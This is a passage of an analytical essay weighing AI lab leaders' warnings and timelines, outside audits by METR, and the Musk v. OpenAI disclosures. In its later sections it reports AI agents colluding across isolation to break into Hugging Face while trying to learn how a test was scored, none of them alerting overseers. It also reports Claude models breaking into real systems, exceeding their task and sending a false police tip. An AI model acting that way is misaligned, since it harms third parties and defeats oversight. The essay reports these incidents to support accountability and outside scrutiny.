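| The content of the warnings | They include the lab's own failures and unsolved problems | They dwell on how powerful its products are |
| The lab's conduct | It sometimes gives up money for safety, for example by delaying training | Its plans are the same as those of a lab that gives no warnings |

Anthropic does fairly well on the items outsiders can check. It supported SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to large developers, so its support was probably not an attempt to keep out start-ups, though the law could still burden a well-funded newcomer. Anthropic's leaders kept up their warnings after the White House turned against them, and the company has disclosed break-ins by its own models. Private records would be the best evidence, but outsiders seldom see any unless a court makes them public.

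Altman's record is more mixed. Two years after proposing the licensing agency, he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. A strategic speaker would have changed position as the politics changed, but a sincere one might have too, if he had come to think that licensing would do more harm than good.

Many leaders are probably both sincere and strategic. Someone who fears AI may notice that talking about that fear attracts talented staff, and choose their words with that in mind. Investors may also prefer founders who believe intensely in the power of AI, which would put believers in charge of labs even if none of them exaggerated.

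Sincerity is also a different question from truth. Leaders can be wrong about a danger they sincerely believe in, and a warning given for cynical reasons can still be true, because a leader's motives don't change the danger itself.

If a leader has a motive to warn of danger, a warning is more likely even if the danger is not real, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Suppose a leader would warn of catastrophe 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not. A forecaster who put the probability of danger at 20% should raise it to only about 22% after hearing the warning. The forecaster should treat the warning as evidence of safety only if they believe leaders warn more often when there is no danger.

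A forecaster who thinks lab leaders' warnings about AI are pure marketing should ignore them and look for people without the same motive. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 partly so that he could speak freely about the risks. Hundreds of academics signed a public statement that year saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They may be wrong too, but a wish to raise a lab's sales would not explain why most of them signed.

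A lab's reassurance deserves as much skepticism as its warnings. A leader who calls a product safe has at least as strong a commercial motive as one who calls it dangerous, and usually faces less political trouble.

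## How accurate have lab leaders' forecasts been?

A leader can sincerely believe a forecast and still be wrong, so it helps to know how earlier forecasts turned out. Few of the deadlines that lab leaders have set since 2024 have passed, so the results so far hint at a pattern but don't show precisely how accurate any leader is.

### Choosing the forecasts

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 statements, including six by Elon Musk and two each by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. The list includes only failed predictions, so it cannot show how often any of these leaders was right.

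The table below selects forecasts by a different rule. It covers the person in charge of AI at each of the six companies that matter most here: Amodei at Anthropic, Altman at OpenAI, Musk at SpaceX, Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind, Zuckerberg at Meta and Mustafa Suleyman at Microsoft. It lists each person's best-known forecast since January 2024 of what AI would do by a stated time, whatever the outcome. If the speaker gave several deadlines on one occasion, the table includes them all. It also includes new dates for an old forecast, but counts them as the same forecast. The rule still favours bold predictions, because journalists report those most.

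Amodei's words come from the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The same month, Anthropic published a summary of its advice to the White House that gave a date for "powerful AI", its more formal name for the "country of geniuses". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported Altman's two goals. Musk's statements come from a post quoted in *Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than humans in 2025* (2024), a World Economic Forum transcript, and a later post reproduced in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026).

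| Speaker, date and place | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 5, 2026 | Main ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025, Council on Foreign Relations | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed on most definitions | Whose code, and which code |
| Amodei, same event | In twelve months AI "may" be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | True of some engineers, false of the industry | "May" cannot fail |
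| Amodei, same event | "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in "two years, three years, maybe four years" | March 2027 to March 2029 | Not due | He was "70 or 80 percent" confident, but of which year? |
| Anthropic, March 2025, advice to the White House | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Not due | "Expect" has no stated probability |
| Altman, October 2025, livestream | "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements | No agreed test |
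| Altman, same event | "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Not due | What "true" requires |
| Musk, March 2024, post on X | AI "smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed | "Smarter" at what |
| Musk, January 2026, Davos | "smarter than any human by the end of this year", or "no later than next year" | End of 2026 or 2027 | Not due | Two deadlines |
| Musk, August 2026, post on X | "anything digital" at "a superhuman level by the end of next year" | End of 2027 | Not due | Leaves out physical work |
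| Hassabis, July 2025, Lex Fridman's podcast | About a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 (paraphrase) | 2030 | Not due | The definition of AGI |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025, Joe Rogan's podcast | "Probably in 2025", AI that works as "a sort of midlevel engineer" | End of 2025 | Probably missed | Writing code, or doing the whole job |
| Suleyman, February 2026, *Financial Times* | "most of those tasks will be fully automated" in "12 to 18 months" (office work) | February to August 2027 | Not due | Whether AI could do the tasks, or companies let it |

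### Musk's moving date

In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", which was about 20 months away (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). By August 2026, 28 months after that guess, he had pushed the date back 24 months to the end of 2027, which was still about 16 months away.

Asked in May 2024 how long it would take to reach AGI, Musk answered "Next year". By late 2025 he was saying that xAI might reach it as soon as 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). In September 2026 he said AI could outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028, according to *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026).

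"Smarter than any human" is vague, but Musk's 2025 prediction was wrong by his own account, since at Davos he described the milestone as still to come. His current date may turn out to be right, because AI has improved enormously since 2024. But he would probably name a date one or two years away whether or not AGI was close, so the likelihood ratio is near 1 and forecasters should barely update on his prediction. Musk ended the Davos interview by saying that, for quality of life, it is better to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right, which may be good advice for living but is a poor rule for forecasting.

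### Altman's research intern

Altman's goal is the one clear success in the table, though OpenAI judged this by its own metrics (Fortune, 2026). *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published on September 6, defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced in it that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements".

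OpenAI also published evidence that makes the claim plausible. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. Success rates had generally risen since January, but over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced. These limits don't contradict the claim, because a human intern also needs supervision, but a stricter judge could have asked for agents to finish multi-day tasks without help.

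A company has much more control over whether it meets a goal like this than over whether most forecasts come true. OpenAI could put staff and computing power into reaching the goal, and could choose a definition its system would meet. A lab's record on such goals is therefore better evidence of whether it delivers what it plans than of how well its leader can predict when AGI will arrive.

### Engineers and office workers

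Zuckerberg expected that Meta and other companies would have AI able to do the work of a midlevel engineer in 2025. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which tracks how often the company's coding agent clearly succeeded without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, Anthropic put the rate at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which implies about 26% in November 2025. These figures are rough because another copy of the model judged the results, but a midlevel engineer who succeeded at only a quarter of open-ended problems could lose the job. AI could already do many of an engineer's well-defined tasks by then, so the forecast could be considered correct under a narrower definition of the job.

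Suleyman's forecast doesn't clearly separate capability, meaning what AI can do, from adoption, meaning what employers use it to do. An AI may be able to draft a contract long before a law firm changes its procedures, buys the software and accepts responsibility for the mistakes. Suleyman said that most tasks in jobs such as law and accounting "will be" automated, which sounds like adoption. If offices still employ plenty of accountants in August 2027, he could reply that he meant capability. A Fortune headline also changed "most" tasks to "all" white-collar work, which is a harder forecast to meet.

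Hassabis gave a probability, which is good practice. AI Productivity, a software site, reports a similar estimate from him and presents it as more cautious than Amodei's. But a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030 would have sounded far-fetched to most people a decade ago.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

When Amodei spoke in March 2025, AI wrote perhaps a quarter of the code at the largest software companies. Google's chief executive had put the share at more than 25% in late 2024, and Microsoft's chief executive guessed 20% to 30% in April 2025, according to ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*. To reach 90% by September, the share would have had to more than triple in six months.

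Amodei did not specify whose code he meant, or whether a script that someone runs once and deletes counts as much as code that runs a bank. Whether his forecast had come true by the deadline depended almost entirely on these choices. In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tried to settle the question for Anthropic in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using public remarks and private conversations with employees. DX, a company that measures developers' productivity, gives a survey figure for the wider industry in *AI-assisted engineering*. It published a later figure in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026).

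| What counts | Late 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Had it reached 90% by the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code across the industry | 22% | 52% | No |
| Code merged at Anthropic, meaning added to its shared codebase | About 50% | More than 80% | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Closer to 90% than to 50% | 90% or more, by leaders' estimates | Possibly |
| Code merged by certain teams at Anthropic | About 90% | Unknown | Yes |

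Critics cited the figures at the top of the table. Around the prediction's deadline, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to assess it and got "Grade: F (Failed Prediction)". The chatbot cited surveys suggesting that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production, and its grade adds no evidence beyond those surveys.

Amodei used the bottom of the table. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He then told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Journalists mostly reported the claim without this qualification. Greenblatt thought Amodei was mainly responsible for the misunderstanding,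 but pointed out that a careful listener could have got roughly the right picture.

Judging the forecast by Anthropic alone seems generous, since its staff can use the newest models and have a strong incentive to use them. A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei: "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code"* doubted this, because AI might write a larger share of the code at companies that do routine work. The DX surveys suggest otherwise, since the industry's share was still well below Anthropic's in the spring of 2026.

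All the industry numbers have problems. DX relies on developers' reports of their own AI use, which it treats as estimates of how much work they hand over, not as counts of code. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) used a stricter method, counting only changes with an explicit AI label in 5,682 open-source projects that much other software depends on. Their share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. These figures are minimums because they exclude unlabelled AI use, but the elevenfold rise supports the direction of Amodei's forecast.

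The forecast looked better as time passed. In January, Nolan reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026) that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, had written no code for over two months. The blogger John Gruber had put the prediction in his calendar in 2025, expecting to laugh at it a year later. He conceded in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines, though he thought Amodei's remarks had been "too facile". In June, Anthropic published its figure of more than 80% for merged code, and explained that leaders' higher estimates had included scripts and experimental code. It called its own figure conservative because some of the lines it could not attribute to Claude were not written by people either.

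Amodei correctly predicted the direction of the change. But on the most natural reading of his forecast as applied to Anthropic, the change he expected within three to six months took at least 14 months, more than twice as long. His timing was much further off for the industry as a whole.

Even a correct forecast of the share of code written by AI would have been less informative than it seemed, because AI tends to write longer code than people do. DX found that the median size of a proposed change grew from 44 to 72 lines in a year. Greenblatt guessed that AI could write 90% of the code while making engineers less than twice as productive. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median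 estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic suspected that this was somewhat high too.

### How outsiders did on the same questions

Greenblatt's record on the 90% question is better than Amodei's. He had expected Amodei's forecast to fail, and in October 2025 he estimated that Anthropic would reach 90% between 9 and 15 months after Amodei spoke. At 14 months the official figure was over 80%, so his estimate was about right or slightly too early. However, he had the advantage of making it seven months after Amodei's forecast.

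The larger disagreement is about powerful AI. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from November 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of meeting Anthropic's date at around 6%. He proposed a test. The forecast has clearly failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot do any of these things:

- run AI research with almost no human help;
- do nearly all the remote scientific work of a typical company or lab;
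- do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

A common way to compare such forecasts is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Greenblatt supposed that Anthropic meant about 50%, which would give it a score of 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time. Greenblatt would score 0.004 if it does not and 0.88 if it does.

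Part of Greenblatt's reasoning is already out of date. He relied on METR's measurements of the longest software tasks AI can complete half the time, where a task's length is how long it takes a person. The trend pointed to 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026. By June, Anthropic reported that METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Greenblatt is not a sceptic about AI in general, since he also saw a roughly 20% chance that misaligned AI would take over the world within ten years, but he still underestimated how much AI would improve in a few months.

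Greenblatt also outlined the milestones AI would have to reach for Anthropic to be right. In March 2026, it would succeed more than half the time at tasks that take one of the lab's engineers a day. He suggested halving METR's figures to estimate performance on a lab's real work, so a METR figure of 16 hours becomes one working day. On that measure, AI was close to Anthropic's schedule in the spring.

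The sketch required that by September 2026 AI could complete most tasks that would take an engineer many months, and that by December it could automate research engineering almost entirely. Public evidence from the autumn falls short of this. OpenAI's agents still needed help with tasks of a few hours, and on November 9 Anthropic judged that its newest model did not meet the threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress. Unreleased models may be more capable.

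Anthropic's own forecast has also varied in confidence and timing. In its full submission to the White House, the company wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is much weaker than the "will emerge" in its summary. A reader commenting on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* traced how Amodei's "could" of 2024 became an expectation and then largely disappeared from the company's posts. Amodei's conditional forecast from June 2026 points to mid-2027 or mid-2028. If early 2027 passes without powerful AI, it will be useful to see whether Anthropic acknowledges the miss or quotes the weaker version.

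Marcus has been right about Musk so far. He offered to bet Musk a million dollars against both the 2024 and the 2026 forecasts, and got no reply. His own record is less secure. In late 2024 he and former OpenAI adviser Miles Brundage bet on how AI would do on ten challenges by the end of 2027, such as writing Pulitzer-quality books. Marcus wrote in September 2026 that AI had solved "approximately zero" of them. But one of the ten was to translate published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check, and AI agents have now done this for some of the longest and hardest proofs.

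Leaders can also be too cautious, an error that a list of missed deadlines would not include. In an interview quoted by Marcus, Altman said in September 2026 that he had not thought a year earlier that the world was on a short path to superintelligence, but now thought it might be.

### What research on company managers adds

Accounting researchers have studied thousands of forecasts by company managers, mostly of their companies' profits. These are much easier to score than forecasts about AGI because the company publishes its actual results a few months later.

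In *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (2005), Jonathan Rogers and Phillip Stocken compared American companies' profit forecasts from the late 1990s with the profits that followed, to find out when managers bias their forecasts. They considered several motives. A company in financial trouble, for example, gains from sounding optimistic, while one in an industry with few competitors may gain from sounding pessimistic, since high profits attract rivals. They also estimated how hard each company's profits were to predict, and found that managers biased forecasts in their own interests mainly when prediction was hard, because investors then could not easily tell a biased forecast from an honest mistake. Investors partly corrected for the bias in good news, but not in bad news.

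The arrival of AGI is among the hardest things to predict, so by this logic leaders' interests should heavily bias the dates they predict. The direction of the bias is less obvious, because a short timeline helps a leader who is raising money but could hurt one who wants to avoid regulation.

Forecasts can also be more optimistic when the result is further away. In Japan, nearly every listed company forecasts its profit for the coming year, so the evidence isn't limited to managers confident enough to volunteer a forecast. *Management Forecasts in Japan* (Kazuo Kato, Douglas Skinner and Michio Kunimura, 2009) found that the forecasts were too optimistic at the start of the year. Managers then cut them as the year went on, so that most companies matched or beat their final forecast. The same companies tended to be too optimistic year after year, and weak performers were the most optimistic.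 Musk's dates for AGI look similar to the optimistic forecasts made at the start of the year, but he has no annual report that would force him to correct them.

Incentives can also make managers pessimistic. In *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki (2004) found that analysts, who often take guidance from managers, forecast too high at the start of the year and slightly too low by the end. Companies could then report better results than expected. This pattern was most common when the company or its executives were going to sell shares after the announcement. A lab planning to sell shares might announce an easy goal for next quarter and an exciting one for 2030.

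Managers do not always know more than outsiders, even about their own companies. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' annual profit forecasts with analysts' and found that the analysts were more accurate about half the time. Managers did better when the result depended on their own decisions, such as what to do with unsold stock, and analysts did better when it depended on the wider economy. This fits the AI record quite well. Amodei's coding forecast came much closer to being right for Anthropic than for the industry, and a lab leader probably has little advantage in predicting how fast law firms will adopt AI.

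Finance executives have also been far too sure of their forecasts. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey used ten years of surveys in which finance executives were asked for a range they were 80% sure would contain the coming year's stock market return. The return fell inside the range in only 36% of more than 13,300 forecasts. Executives who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own companies. This is a reason to be wary of treating Amodei's "70 or 80 percent" as a measured probability.

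None of these numbers applies directly to AGI forecasts. Profit forecasts cover months, can be checked against an exact figure and are made regularly, so managers can learn from their errors and investors can punish them. AGI may arrive only once, and people may still disagree about whether it has. The studies are more useful for judging which AI forecasts to distrust most than for deciding how many years to add to a forecast.

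### What the record supports

Five of the deadlines in the table have passed. Amodei's forecast cannot be scored because he used the word "may". Of the other four, one succeeded by the company's own judgment and three missed, though Zuckerberg's miss is debatable. Someone who started with no opinion about the leaders' success rate and treated these four as a random sample could say with 90% confidence only that the rate is between about 8% and 66%. Even this overstates the evidence, because the four are not a random sample and all concern the same few years of rapid progress.

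All three incorrect forecasts were too early. That is a reason to push a leader's date back somewhat, especially if the leader has moved it before, but not to expect that the predicted change will never come. A forecaster who dismissed the 90% claim in September 2025 would have been badly surprised by the following spring.

The coding case suggests that written figures with a stated method are a better guide to present capability. Amodei's "absolutely true" and Anthropic's later "more than 80%" were both about Anthropic, but only the second came with a definition. Statements of intention have been the most accurate, but this is based on a single example, whose outcome OpenAI could partly control.

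The table records no results for forecasts of danger. The most nearly testable one is Amodei's September 2026 warning about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. He warned only that a swarm might become able to do this, so the absence of a takeover by then would not prove him wrong.

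## What have outside checks found that public statements did not say?

Outsiders can check what a lab says about its current models only if they have access, and in 2026 a few of them got it. METR, a nonprofit that had assessed OpenAI's models in 2025, examined Anthropic's risk report, the speed of Anthropic's research and a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed private emails and notes going back to the company's founding.

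### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covered models up to July 15, rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low. It added that the evidence could still support the old rating.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the rating. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

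Their best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for the low rating matters more here than the rating itself. If good monitoring keeps the risk low, it may stay low as models improve, but if the models' limited capabilities keep it low, the next model could raise it.

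The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have reached a reasonable rating but been too confident that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model.

METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February report that covered automated research. That part described the risk of catastrophe as very low, and METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this.

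### How much faster is research at Anthropic?

Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the threshold in its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less reassuring, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The public sentence was literally true, but METR thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

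METR then made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is probably the deepest outside look at a frontier lab so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on it for eleven weeks, ending on October 29. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The scores included those of unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to those models. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of AI models for the work.

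METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
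| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the true uncertainty is larger. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it was. METR also drew on other evidence for its overall judgement, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

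METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the gains may be smaller in messier work.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. That sounds hard to square with a doubling of overall progress, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how both could be true. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her estimate has three steps:

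1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on the quality of the lab's methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. For example, if each had supplied half of past progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2.
2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need compute too. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
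3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes even more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain. It shows that the staff's answers are not absurd, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The biggest weakness is that outsiders can't check most of this. METR wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The stated reason was that the material could help other developers go faster, and a rival could certainly use a list of the methods that worked. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. Readers have to trust METR on the most important part of its case, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

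METR published the assessment on November 5, after Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold and before the company said on November 10 that it had. Cotra argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text before publication, so it probably knew the main finding before the public did. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

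METR's work supported Anthropic on one point. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company crediting the unusually large improvement in Claude Mythos Preview to human research and admitting that it could not show the public its best evidence. METR later found that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's explanation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

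The public learned about the July attack on Hugging Face in stages. OpenAI gave its account in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research published theirs on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had begun work a week before OpenAI revealed more at the Black Hat security conference, according to Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

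| When in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| July | Early reports | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| Early August | OpenAI, at Black Hat | More details of the attack |
| By August 26 | OpenAI, in its technical report | The main culprit was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release |
| August 26 | Wijk and colleagues | About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and about 700 joined the attack |
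| By November | OpenAI | On July 19, five agents had also run commands on OpenAI's own research computers |

Wijk and colleagues spent six days in total at OpenAI, and their report covers events from June 26 to July 13. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

Early accounts of the break-in gave little idea of its scale, though OpenAI had not hidden that it happened. Cotra, quoted in Defense One (2026), called it "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier incidents. The investigators also found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI and none did (Axios, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, 2026), which should worry a lab that hopes its models will report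 one another.

It is unclear how much of this OpenAI knew in July. California alleges that the company heard about the attack from Hugging Face, so OpenAI's first account may have been incomplete because it was still finding out what had happened. OpenAI acknowledged that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis, so comparing the two final reports understates how much the outsiders contributed.

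The events of July 19 happened six days after the end of the period the investigators covered. OpenAI's account of them appears in Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, from November. An honest report with almost nothing cut can still miss something important because it happened the following week.

### Claude's break-ins and the false police tip

Anthropic's own search for incidents missed one that staff later found while preparing for an outside check. On July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, before METR had read anything, staff collecting transcripts to share with it found a set that the search had missed. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic disclosed on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

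Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many, and found no other cases as severe.

On October 9 Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

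No auditor was involved. The police had the tip but probably couldn't tell that an AI had sent it, so they depended on Anthropic to search its records and tell them. Anthropic published several accounts of Claude's misbehaviour between late July and early September, but none seems to have mentioned the tip. It is unclear whether the September search missed it or found it and ranked it below a break-in. A lab that reports no incidents for the past two months may have had some it hasn't found yet.

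The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran the test itself, so it could report the results without waiting for Anthropic. On August 4 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The model did this in nine of AISI's 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic published its own analysis 80 days after AISI's report.

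AISI's report also undercuts one of Anthropic's explanations for the other break-ins. In a letter to Congress, the company wrote that those break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the tests to the internet, not as evidence of misaligned goals. But AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, and the model still went beyond its task.

On August 31, Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic walked back the letter and that Dario Amodei agreed in October that the company could have handled it better.

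### What Musk v. OpenAI brought out

Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024, arguing that they had betrayed the nonprofit mission he had helped fund. The case went to trial in spring 2026. Unlike METR, lawyers can question witnesses under oath and force the other side to hand over documents. OpenAI published some of Musk's emails itself, in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), to defend its reputation.

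| Date | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | OpenAI announces $1 billion in funding commitments | Musk wants a figure well above $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" |
| December 2015 and January 2016 | OpenAI promises to encourage its researchers to publish | Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, writes that OpenAI should become less open as it gets closer to building AI; Musk replies "Yup" |
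| November 2017 | OpenAI describes itself as a nonprofit | Brockman doubts in his notes that he can say they are committed to the nonprofit |
| February 2018 | OpenAI says Musk is leaving its board to avoid a future conflict with Tesla's AI work | Musk tells colleagues that only Tesla could hope to rival Google |
| November 2023 | The board says Altman was "not consistently candid" with it | Sutskever has sent directors a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" |

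The announced $1 billion was the most misleading number, because anyone who used it to estimate OpenAI's budget would have guessed far too high. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The announcement may still have been sincere, because Musk had privately promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

Sutskever wrote in his email that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. The public promise of openness was therefore partly a way to attract researchers, and two founders had agreed within weeks that it would not last.

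The other documents are harder to interpret. Brockman wrote that if OpenAI professed its commitment to the nonprofit and became a for-profit company three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI says that Musk's lawyers quoted his notes out of context, and the passage could show that Brockman was trying not to lie. Sutskever testified that much of his memo relied on what Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had told him. The memo shows how serious the accusations were, but it does not prove that all of them were true.

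The founders' private messages about the danger of AI match their public statements fairly closely. In May 2015, three months after his public warning about superhuman machine intelligence, Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In February 2023, Musk texted Altman that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Altman's email was also a pitch for what became OpenAI, so it is imperfect evidence that he was sincere. Still, if the founders made up their fears for the public, that would not explain why they also expressed them to each other.

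Private statements can also be poor forecasts. In a December 2018 email, Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of mattering next to Google unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. Microsoft's $1 billion investment the next year arguably met that condition, so the forecast was not strictly wrong. But an outsider who had read the email would probably have underestimated OpenAI.

### Who gets checked, and on whose terms

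In September, Amodei admitted that Anthropic still chooses what its reports include and omit. As a remedy, he proposed that labs give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and that it would have no veto over their publishing risk analyses, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Three weeks later, METR could publish its conclusions on research speed, but not most of its best evidence.

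That assessment and the Hugging Face investigation suggest a trade-off, because evaluators who see more secrets have more that they can't repeat. The report from six days at OpenAI had few important redactions, while the one from eleven weeks at Anthropic had many.

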